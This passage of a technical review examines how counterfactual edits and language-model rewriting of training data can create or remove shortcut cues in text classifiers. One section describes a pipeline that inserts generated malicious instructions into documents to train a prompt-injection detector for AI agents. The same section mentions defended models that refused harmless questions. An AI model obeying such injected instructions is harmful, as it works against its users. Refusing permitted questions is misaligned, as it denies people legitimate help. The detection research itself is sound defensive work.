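The formula assumes that a word's presence, the edits and the label changes are independent, which is unrealistic for human edits. Suppose editors find it easier to turn a bad review into a good one, and reverse 20 of the 30 negative "horror" reviews but none of the 10 positive ones. Half of the labels have changed, but the edited set is still unbalanced, with 10 negative and 30 positive reviews. Editors also reverse a review by changing its opinion words, so label changes are tied to edits of particular words. "Great" was among the words workers added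 most often when making a review positive, which gives it a new link with that label. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat their result as a guideline. They advise editors to change the label about half the time, regardless of which words they edit, and to check the finished data for biases.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues against treating every link between a word and a label as a problem. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The link between "pizza" and positive reviews could easily fail in another collection, whereas the link with "amazing" would fail only if people used the word differently or negated it more often. Developers cannot distinguish these cases from word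 counts alone, so they need to know something about the task. For film reviews, this means breaking the link between genre and label, but not necessarily making "amazing" neutral.

### Edits that change only some of the evidence

Minimal edits can also teach a model to ignore useful evidence. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example from natural language inference. The premise describes a woman with two children who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. An editor makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". "Two" now occurs with both labels, so a model learns from this pair that the number does not matter, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have made the hypothesis false.

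Joshi and He analyse this problem with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has robust features x_r, whose relation to the label is stable, and spurious features x_s, whose relation to it can change:

x_r | y ~ N(yμ_r, σ_r²I)

x_s | y ~ N(yμ_s, σ_s²I)

N(m, σ²I) is a normal distribution with mean m and independent noise of variance σ² in each feature. Each group of features has opposite means for the two labels, so a linear model fitted to the original data uses both groups.

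An ideal edit reverses the label and moves x_r by −2yμ_r, to where examples of the other label usually lie, but leaves x_s unchanged. In the combined data, the average of x_s is then zero for both labels, so the fitted model gives it no weight. If the edit changes only some of the robust features, x_r1, and leaves the others, x_r2, unchanged, the average of x_r2 is also zero for both labels, and the model gives it no weight either.

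Whether partial edits help depends on how much of the robust evidence they cover. Set the noise variances, ‖μ_r‖² and ‖μ_s‖² to 1, and let a = ‖μ_r1‖² be the edited share of the robust signal. Joshi and He define the error as the average squared difference from the predictions of a model that uses all the robust features and no spurious ones. They measure it on data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Under these definitions,

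error without edits = 1/6

error with partial edits = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

Partial edits therefore do more harm than good if they cover less than half of the robust signal. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.77, which does not match their definitions, but the qualitative result is the same with either threshold.

They then trained RoBERTa on 700 inference examples and 700 edited versions, using one type of edit at a time. The baseline used the same number of ordinary examples.

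| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Models trained on word replacements or insertions did well on the same type of edit but worse than the baseline on the other types shown. Models trained on phrase replacements did better on other types of edit, probably because phrase replacements cover a wider range of changes. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He mixed more types of edit without enlarging the training set.

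The harm was smaller on a set of yes-or-no questions, where training on word replacements improved results for every type of edit tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the model could still learn from the rest to use other evidence.

### Equal numbers of edited and ordinary examples

Developers could spend the time it takes to edit an example on collecting a new one instead. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared the two options for natural language inference. One training set, from the same project as the edited film reviews, contained 1,700 SNLI originals and their edited versions, 8,300 examples in all. The other contained 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples.

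RoBERTa trained on the edited set did no better on MNLI than RoBERTa trained on the ordinary set of the same size. It did do better than RoBERTa trained on the 1,700 originals alone, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this improvement came from more varied language. The originals contained 21,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 42,500 in the edited set and 60,200 in the ordinary set. Editing therefore added less new language per example than collecting new text.

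The edited data also strengthened an existing cue, the link between negation and contradiction. Huang and colleagues added "and false is not true", a phrase that does not affect the correct label, to the test hypotheses. The model trained on edits did worse on these than the model trained on the originals alone. Joshi and He found a likely reason in the same data. Workers had often used negation to create contradictions, so words like "not" predicted that label more strongly after the edits. On inference examples where negation did not signal a contradiction, their model trained on edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for one trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

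Joshi and He also found that edits helped on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. In larger sets, ordinary examples were more useful. With the full set of edits, BERT scored 60.2%, compared with 59.7% for ordinary data. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% with ordinary data.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) give a more favourable account in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, which appeared in the same month as the paper by Huang and colleagues. They also use a linear model, but ask why a classifier would rely on irrelevant words at all. In their model, a hidden common cause z influences both a relevant feature x₁ and an irrelevant feature x₂, and only x₁ affects the label. For a film review, x₁ might be the opinion words and x₂ the genre words. A classifier gives x₂ no weight when x₁ is measured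 exactly, but some weight when x₁ is noisy, because x₂ then helps to estimate x₁. With all effects and variances set to 1, the weights for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 without noise, and 0.6 and 0.2 with noise. Kaushik and colleagues argue that imperfect learning from limited data has a similar effect to noise. An edit changes x₁ regardless of z, which breaks the link between x₂ and the label.

The objection about partial edits remains open after this analysis, because a single feature x₁ represents all the relevant evidence. More informative are the experiments in which Kaushik and colleagues replaced parts of the original training reviews with random words. When they replaced the passages that workers had edited, an SVM's accuracy fell by about 11 points on IMDb and 29 on Yelp. When they replaced everything else, it fell by about 10 points on IMDb but rose by 1.5 on Yelp. The edited passages therefore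 contained most of the evidence that also worked on other kinds of review. The pattern was weaker for BERT, which lost 31.4 points on Yelp without the edited passages and 13.6 without the rest.

They also repeated the comparison between training on 3,400 originals and training on a mix of originals and edits totalling 3,400, using test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. The edits helped all four classifiers on all three datasets. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.3% on Amazon, from 72.6% to 82.8% on Twitter and from 84.3% to 86.6% on Yelp. Some of the gains in the earlier study had depended on unequal class sizes. For naive Bayes on Amazon, the gain was 15.7 points in the earlier study and 4.3 with balanced classes.

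Minimal edits have worked better for sentiment than for inference. One likely reason is that words such as "excellent" and "awful" express the same opinion about films and other products, and each review usually contains several that an editor can change. An inference can depend on almost any word, so a few common types of edit miss much of the evidence. The inference set also had about four edits per original, while the review set had only one, so the inference data lost more variety.

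The quality of the edits also matters. Kaushik and colleagues tried four automatic methods designed to change a text's sentiment while preserving its content. In 40 of 48 comparisons, adding the methods' output gave lower accuracy on new kinds of text than using the same number of original texts.

### Keeping the subject and rewriting the rest

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, relaxed the rule that edits should be minimal. Their method keeps the things a sentence is about and writes new text around them. It works in three steps:

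1. A program links words and phrases in the original sentence to ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. Most of the selected items are nouns, such as "film" and "source material", and few express an opinion.
2. A version of GPT-2 trained only on positive or only on negative sentences writes the new text. To reverse a negative sentence, the method uses the positive version.
3. A search procedure looks for fluent text that contains all the selected concepts.

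The search chooses the text y that maximises

p(y | x) − λ Σⱼ (1 − Cⱼ)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the language model gives to the text y after an opening x. Cⱼ is 1 if the text contains concept j and 0 if not, and λ is a large penalty for each missing concept. The opening is either the first word of the original sentence or its longest neutral beginning.

In one example, a reviewer had to rent a Dreamcast to play a game but cannot wait to buy it for the PS2. In the version with the longer opening, the reviewer still rents the Dreamcast but ends by not recommending the game for the PS2. The antonym method only changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" at the start, so the review was still positive but now had a negative label.

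Howard and colleagues compared the methods using training sets of 8,173 sentences. Each augmented set contained 2,203 altered texts, and the rest were original sentences from IMDb reviews. They used RoBERTa as the classifier and averaged the scores over 30 training runs.

| Altered texts in the training data | IMDb: ordinary | IMDb: edited by hand | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
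| None | 93.2% | 92.1% | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Automatic deletions and replacements | 91.7% | 91.9% | 77.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Antonyms | 92.7% | 94.2% | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Rewritten, first word kept | 92.6% | 93.4% | 78.9% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| Rewritten, neutral opening kept | 92.9% | 94.8% | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Edited by hand | 93.1% | 96.1% | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

The rewritten texts did better than both kinds of automatic minimal edit on Twitter, Yelp and Amazon. Hand edits did better than rewriting on Twitter, about as well on Amazon and slightly worse on Yelp. Rewriting gained at most 1.5 points on these three datasets compared with using no altered texts. None of the methods improved accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews, where the old cues still predict the label.

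These results do not show whether looser rewriting is better in itself, because the methods also differed in how often they produced the intended sentiment. When Howard and colleagues checked a sample without seeing the intended labels, only about half of the texts with a neutral opening had changed sentiment, and the share was lower for the automatic minimal edits. Hand edits had far more reliable labels. A fairer comparison would use looser rewrites whose labels people had checked. The rewriting method also used versions of GPT-2 trained on labelled sentences from another collection of film reviews, which gave it an extra advantage.

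The retained concepts seem to matter. When the researchers removed the requirement to include them, accuracy fell on every test set except ordinary IMDb reviews. This fits the "horror" example, in which a subject stops predicting the label once it occurs with both labels. Staying closer to the original wording mattered less. The researchers generated several rewrites of each sentence and trained one classifier on the most similar ones and another on the least similar. The first classifier reached 92.0% accuracy on Amazon and 77.7% on Twitter, compared with 91.5% and 77.0% for the second, and the two were almost equal on Yelp.

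The rewritten texts' advantage over automatic minimal edits probably does not come from more varied language. A smaller share of their word pairs were distinct (0.38 to 0.45, compared with 0.56 to 0.58 for the automatic edits). Collection size may explain some of this gap, because the share tends to fall as a collection grows and there were more rewritten texts. But hand edits formed the largest collection and still scored 0.49, higher than the rewritten texts.

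Rewriting can also add a label cue. One version of GPT-2 wrote all the new positive texts and another wrote all the new negative ones, so any consistent difference between their outputs could become a cue, like the pharmacy in the product example. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that generated text may contain such patterns, but they did not test for them. A partial-input baseline, trained on the texts with the opinion words removed, could show how well these patterns predict the label.

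Researchers still use minimal edits, now often written by larger language models. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes prompting GPT-4o for the smallest change that reverses a text's sentiment. Its example changes "I love this movie" to "I dislike this movie". *CoBA* (2025) takes a looser approach. A program breaks a text into statements of who did what to whom and changes some of them, then a language model writes a new text from the result.

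Some recent experiments do not separate the effect of editing from the effect of extra data. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares BERT trained on 500 examples with BERT trained on the same 500 plus their edited versions. *Macro* (2026) adds edited texts to the full training set. Its edits improved accuracy on two multilingual datasets, while another method's edits lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. Extra examples can therefore reduce accuracy if their quality is poor, but a gain over the smaller original set does not show that editing was a better use of effort than collecting more text.

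## Whole contexts rewritten by a language model

The film-review methods keep part of each original text, from nearly all of its wording to only the things it mentions. Rewriting the whole context with a language model keeps less and avoids repeated passages, but a cue can still survive because the prompt usually contains the label or a text that reveals it.

### Inventing a passage, then replacing the original

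Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transplant Then Regenerate*, describe a system called LMTransplant. It makes each new example in three steps:

1. A language model reads the original text and writes a sentence that could follow it.
2. The model reads both and writes a sentence that could come before them.
3. The model writes a new text to take the original's place between the two invented sentences. Only this middle text joins the training data.

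One original is the question "How big is our galaxy in diameter?", from a dataset that labels questions by the type of answer, here a number. The invented sentences mention astronomers' interest in the galaxy's size and its diameter of about 100,000 light-years. The new text asks roughly how many stars the Milky Way contains. This is a different question with the same label, whereas a paraphrase would have asked for the diameter again.

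The prompt for the first two steps does not include the label, but the label is usually clear from the original text. A sentence written to follow an enthusiastic film review will probably be enthusiastic too. The prompt for the third step includes the label and the original, with an instruction to write a text of similar length, format and style, because differences between training and test texts can lower accuracy. The invented sentences also keep the new text on the same theme, so any cue in the theme or style stays paired with its label. If most horror reviews in a dataset are negative, LMTransplant will turn a negative horror review into another in new words.

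Wang and colleagues tested whether the new texts help when labelled data are scarce. They took ten examples per label, generated three new texts from each, and trained a small language model called ModernBERT. These are its average accuracies over ten repeats:

| Training data | Film-review sentiment | Type of question | Requests to a voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 52.3% | 50.8% | 78.1% |
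| With paraphrases | 61.1% | 58.9% | 82.7% |
| With LMTransplant, following sentence only | 64.3% | 58.4% | 82.5% |
| With LMTransplant, both sentences | 66.2% | 60.9% | 84.1% |
| With more real examples | 65.4% | 74.3% | 88.2% |

LMTransplant did about as well as additional real examples on film reviews, but 13 points worse on question types. The only ablation (an experiment that removes part of a method to see what that part contributes) tested a version with only a following sentence, and showed that a fuller invented passage helps. It does not show whether stating the label does harm, or whether the new texts make a classifier rely less on shortcuts. The test sets came from the same collections as the training data, so a cue that worked in training would also have worked in testing.

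### Documents, queries and instructions from separate calls

A generator can also write the context before the target item exists. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built training data in this way for a classifier that looks for malicious instructions in the documents an AI agent reads. The classifier judges one sentence at a time, so that sentence is the target item, and the context is the user's query and the rest of the document. Their pipeline has five steps:

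1. One call to a language model generates clean documents, based on examples from banking, workplace messaging and travel.
2. A second call generates queries that a user might make about a document.
3. A third call generates malicious instructions for the same document.
4. A program inserts each instruction at a random sentence boundary. It labels the inserted sentences malicious and all the others benign.
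5. The program pairs every query for a document with every version of that document.

The first call writes the document before the instruction exists, so it cannot fit the document to the instruction. Each finished document contains sentences with both labels, and each query occurs with every instruction, so neither the document's topic nor the query reveals which sentence is malicious. The third call, however, is given the label. Its prompt asks only for malicious instructions, because the label depends on what the instruction says. These instructions may share habits of phrasing that the documents lack, and a classifier could learn those habits.

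Inserting the instruction at a random point removes position as a cue. Suppose a document has 20 sentences and the instruction is one sentence long. If the program always put the instruction last, a rule that flagged the final sentence would never be wrong. If the program chose equally among all 21 places, each would hold the instruction in one of 21 documents on average, and position would carry no information about the label. Position had become a cue for the defended models described earlier, which refused harmless questions that came late in a prompt.

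Pairing every query with every version creates repetition. With five queries and five instructions, one document becomes 25 examples. Each of its original sentences appears in all 25, always labelled benign, and each instruction appears in five, always labelled malicious. All versions of a document therefore belong on the same side of the split.

Liu and colleagues say they use separate calls to increase variety and avoid fixed combinations, and random insertion to stop the classifier from relying on position. These are sound reasons, but they are not measurements of the design's effect on shortcuts.

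### Rewriting misinformation that contains a planted cue

Experiments with a known cue provide more direct evidence. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 8B to rewrite texts in 16 misinformation datasets so that an irrelevant feature matched the correct label in training and the opposite label in the test set. For example, false texts might be negative in tone and true texts positive in training, with the reverse in the test set.

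They then tried three ways of removing the cue, again with a language model:

- **Paraphrase** restates the text.
- **Summary** condenses the text and leaves out whatever is irrelevant to whether it is true.
- **Neutral** overwrites the cue with a neutral version, such as neutral sentiment.

Unlike ordinary augmentation, this procedure rewrites every text before both training and classification, so developers who adopted it would have to run the language model on each new text. The table gives BERT's average accuracy over the 16 datasets, which was 78.1% without a planted cue.

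| Planted cue | No rewriting | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Traces of general rewriting | 17.3% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Author's apparent age | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Author's apparent gender | 74.3% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

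Rewriting seems to remove a cue only if it changes the feature that carries it. Paraphrasing worked best against the vocabulary cue, probably because it replaced the planted words. It did little against the sentiment cue, since a faithful paraphrase of an angry text is still angry.

The published improvements look larger than they are because they are relative. The biggest, 838%, is a rise from 6.8% to 63.9% for a detector called DISC. For sentiment, BERT's best result was 40.0%, below the 50% that guessing would give on a balanced test set, so BERT was probably still following the cue in many cases. Combining two strategies helped on one dataset, about vaccines, where DeBERTa scored 44.8% with neutral sentiment, 58.0% with summaries, and 66.8% or 69.2% with both, depending on the combination.

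The results for age and gender give an idea of how much rewriting lowers performance when there is little of a shortcut to remove. Llama imitated these traits poorly, and experts' judgments of the intended age or gender agreed with the instructions hardly more than chance would predict. BERT lost less than five points from the planted cue and another 1.6 to 3.8 points from the rewriting. Wan and colleagues suggest that rewriting sometimes changes whether a text is true.

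### Targeted rewriting for bots and fact-checking

Zheng, Wan and colleagues (*Bot Meets Shortcut*, 2025) ran a similar test on detectors of social bots, which are automated accounts that imitate people. They chose the training accounts so that sentiment, emotion, topic or personal values matched the label, then tested the detectors with the pattern reversed or absent. Accuracy fell by an average of 32% relative to detectors trained without the cue. Their remedies, which use tweets rewritten by a language model, raised accuracy by an average of 56% relative to the lowered scores.

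Taken together, these averages seem to imply more than a full recovery, since a score that falls by 32% and then rises by 56% ends up 6% above its starting point. But very low scores inflate the second average. Here are the results for a classifier based on RoBERTa, with sentiment as the cue and the pattern reversed in the test:

| Dataset | Trained without the cue | Trained with the cue | Half of each class rewritten | Text encoder retrained on rewrites |
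|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 94.5% | 56.5% | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| Cresci-2017 | 88.4% | 28.7% | 66.7% | 69.0% |
| TwiBot-20 | 68.2% | 5.1% | 28.8% | 41.5% |

On TwiBot-20, the best remedy improved accuracy by more than 700% in relative terms, yet the detector still misclassified most accounts.

These rewrites were also close to minimal edits. The prompt included the cue and the account's label, with an instruction to change as few words as possible. The results therefore support balancing a known cue across the labels, but are weak evidence for writing whole new contexts. A full rewrite would be a particular problem in this task because a person's tweet rewritten by a language model is partly machine-written, which could blur the distinction the detector has to learn.

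An earlier method, RAZOR, rewrites only the training texts most likely to contain a shortcut, and developers do not need to name the cue. Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024), in *RAZOR*, represent each text d by a vector ĝ(d) that combines how distinctive its words are with where they occur. The text's shortcut score is

γ(d) = 1 − the average of cos(ĝ(d), ĝ(d′)) over all texts d′ with a different label

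A high score means the words and their positions are unusual for the other labels. GPT-3.5 writes several new versions of each high-scoring text from a prompt that states the label, and a second call checks that the label still fits. RAZOR replaces the original with the lowest-scoring version, then repeats the process. The dataset stays the same size, so improvements cannot come from having more examples.

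Yang and colleagues tested RAZOR on FEVER, where a classifier decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Negation in the claim is a known cue for "refutes". Rewriting removed 36% of the negations in a sample of claims and raised BERT's accuracy from 64.1% to 66.7% on a test set designed without such cues. They also trained BERT on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and tested it on MNLI, where RAZOR raised its F1 by 5.1 points, from 62.8 to 67.9. The paper reports this gain as 8.14 points, but that is the relative increase in per cent. The scores had standard deviations of about three points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

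An ablation replaced the word-and-position vectors with ordinary text embeddings but still used GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting. This version did worse, which suggests that the choice of texts to rewrite matters. But the comparison used the ordinary FEVER test set, where negation still predicts the label, so it does not isolate the effect on shortcuts.

### Editing a known cue at test time

Developers can also leave the training data and the model alone and edit each text before classifying it. In the method of Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, an editor makes one version of text x for each possible value s of the cue. The method then averages the model's predictions for these versions:

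f(x) = Σₛ wₛ M(τ(x, s))

Here τ(x, s) is the text x edited so that the cue has value s, M is the model's probability for label 1, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. If the cue is gender in a biography, the model classifies one version about a man and one about a woman. With fixed weights, the weighted average of the two probabilities is the same whichever version was the original.

Suppose a cue has two values, A and B. In the training data, A occurs in 95% of examples with label 1 and 5% of examples with label 0, and B occurs in the rest. Suppose also that a text's other evidence gives label 1 a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. A model that has learned the training pattern exactly multiplies these odds by 19 for A and divides them by 19 for B. It therefore predicts 0.99 for the version with A and 0.17 for the version with B, and the simple average of the two is 0.58.

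This average is too close to 0.5, but it still rises as the other evidence for label 1 gets stronger. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an average with any fixed weights ranks texts as well as the best predictor that ignores the cue. To also give the right probability, each weight must equal the probability of that cue value given the other evidence. Here the weights are 0.77 for A and 0.23 for B, which give the correct average of 0.8. Developers can sometimes estimate these weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text.

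The researchers tested the method with six language models on two tasks. The first was to tell lawyers' biographies from paralegals', with gender as the cue. The second was to judge solutions to maths problems, where the cue was an opinion at the end, such as "I think this solution is correct". In both tasks, the cue matched the label 95% of the time in training, and the association was reversed in the test.

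| Method | AUROC, maths | AUROC, occupation |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Cue removed from the text | 0.662 | 0.942 |
| Simple average over the edited versions | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Model trained on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

(Results for models trained to predict only the label.)

Editing worked as well as balanced training data on the biographies, though not on the maths problems. It needs no labelled data or retraining, but developers must know the cue and all its possible values. They also need an editor that changes only the cue, which is easy when the cue is an opinion at the end of a solution but much harder when it is the many small habits that distinguish one news publisher from another. Regenerating contexts in training can weaken cues that nobody has listed, provided that the writer has no information about the label.

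### Rewrites that change too little

A rewriting method may leave the text almost unchanged. Mayaleh and Mayaleh (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning*, translated 5,000 film reviews into French and back into English. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each review and its back-translated version was 0.9999, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. In both of their published examples, the excerpt was unchanged.

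Such copies leave every cue in place and add repetition. A classifier should also learn very little from them, yet adding them raised the accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, from 83.0% to 98.3%. Training on the translated reviews alone gave 83.1%. One explanation is that the training data contained near-copies of the test reviews, as in the Reddit audit.

The paper states that only the training data were augmented and that all test reviews were originals. It describes test sets of 10%, which would be 500 of the 5,000 original reviews. But its error counts for another augmentation method, word substitution, cover 1,000 test reviews for BERT and 2,000 for the random forest. These are 10% and 20% of the enlarged collection of 10,000 reviews, which suggests that the split came after augmentation, although the counts alone don't prove it.

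Back-translation can change text more than this. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate with a different intermediate language for each copy. They measured change as one minus a BERT-based similarity score, and found 0.20 for back-translated film reviews and 0.39 for LMTransplant. The two studies' measures are not directly comparable, but both show that developers should check how much a method changes their own texts before relying on it.

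### Rewrites that change the label

Freer rewriting carries the opposite risk, that the old label no longer fits, which is especially likely when the label depends on a single fact. Wan and colleagues mention the false claim "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki". A language model that corrected the city while paraphrasing would produce a true claim labelled false.

Wang and colleagues checked LMTransplant's labels by having a language model classify the texts:

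| Texts | Film-review sentiment | Type of question | Requests to a voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.0% | 67.5% | 95.4% |
| LMTransplant | 96.9% | 71.5% | 93.5% |

(Share of texts for which the model's answer matched the label.)

The checking model's labels differed from almost a third of the original question labels, so it is unreliable for that task. The higher agreement for generated texts on two of the tasks may mean that they express their labels more plainly than real texts do, which would give a classifier fewer difficult cases to learn from. Discarding every text that fails the check could make this worse, because it would remove ambiguous texts as well as wrong ones. If the same model writes and checks the texts, as in RAZOR's main experiments, it may also repeat its own mistakes. People should therefore check a sample without seeing the intended labels, as Howard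 and colleagues did with their rewritten reviews.

### When the generator's style marks the label

Even with correct labels and varied wording, the new contexts can contain a cue if the language model tailors them to the label, as with the pharmacies in the product example. This could happen with LMTransplant, RAZOR and the bot rewrites, which all put the label in the prompt.

The cue may also be machine-written style itself, if it is more common in one class. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, show that classifiers pick up this style. They trained sentiment, news-topic and spam classifiers, some on real texts only and others on data that included machine-written texts, and tried to tell the two kinds apart from their outputs. In one method, they give a classifier 200 texts and measure its average confidence in the correct labels. If confidence on machine-written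 texts is above a threshold, they conclude that the training data included such texts. Methods of this kind had an average accuracy of 86.8% across three mixtures of training data.

Wu and colleagues did not test what happens when only one class contains machine-written text, but the misinformation experiments come closer to that case. In one, the planted cue was only the trace left by a general instruction, such as a request to paraphrase, with no particular tone or sentiment. BERT's accuracy still fell from 78.1% to 17.3%. Paraphrasing all the texts again raised it only to 38.8%, so a second rewrite did not erase the traces of the first.

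Refusals can create an even clearer cue. When Wan and colleagues asked Llama to rewrite texts as if the author were of a certain age or gender, it often refused to rewrite misinformation and cited the misinformation as the reason. If developers left these refusals in a dataset, the refusals would appear only in the misinformation class.

Developers usually generate text because one class is rare. If they generate texts only for that class, the style of machine-written text can become a cue for its label, just as traces of editing could for the smaller classes in the Reddit audit.

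Generating equal numbers of texts for each class would weaken the cue but not remove it. If developers have 1,000 real texts of a common class and 100 of a rare one, and generate 900 for each, machine-written texts would make up 90% of the rare class and 47% of the common one. To remove the cue, the proportion of machine-written texts has to be the same in both classes. Developers could keep only 100 real texts of the common class and generate 900, or have the same model rewrite every text in both classes. The style of the generated texts must also not differ between classes, so the prompts should be the same apart from what the task requires.

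### Checks before training

A simple calculation can make some choices in a synthetic dataset independent of the label. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic data about fictitious organisations to train a model to choose among described options, such as which office should handle a court letter. Many questions include the option "none of these", and some explicitly mark it as a way to abstain. If the mark appeared mainly when "none of these" was correct, it would reveal the answer.

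To prevent this, a hash of the question's identifier determines whether the mark appears. The hash does not use the label, and about half of the questions get the mark. The option's wording is still the same within each data source, so Antunes and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not prepare the model for other ways of saying "none of these".

Two checks cover most of the problems described here for generated text. The first is to split the seed material by source before generating anything, so that no source appears in more than one split. Seed material is whatever the generator starts from, such as original texts, example documents or lists of names.

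The second check is to train a simple classifier on surface features of the context, such as its length, punctuation and common words, and require that it do no better than chance on texts from the held-out seeds. This requirement needs a margin of error. With two equally common labels and 1,000 independent test examples, a classifier that guesses will score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of tests. With 100 examples, the range is about 40% to 60%, so a cue that allows 55% accuracy could easily be missed. Developers who keep regenerating the data until it passes should use fresh test seeds each time, because repeated attempts will eventually pass by luck.

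A classifier limited to surface features can miss a topic or a combination of words, so it helps to add a neural partial-input baseline. In tasks such as named entity recognition, where context is legitimate evidence, chance is the wrong standard. For these tasks, developers have to decide which evidence should remain and test for the rest.

Passing these checks would show that the data lack an easy cue, but not that regeneration improved a classifier. Researchers could test that by generating two datasets of equal size with the same generator and seeds, including the label in the prompt for only one. They could then compare how well the contexts alone predict the label in each dataset, and how well classifiers trained on each perform when a known cue is reversed. The ablations of LMTransplant and RAZOR vary the invented passage and the choice of texts, but always keep the label in the prompt.
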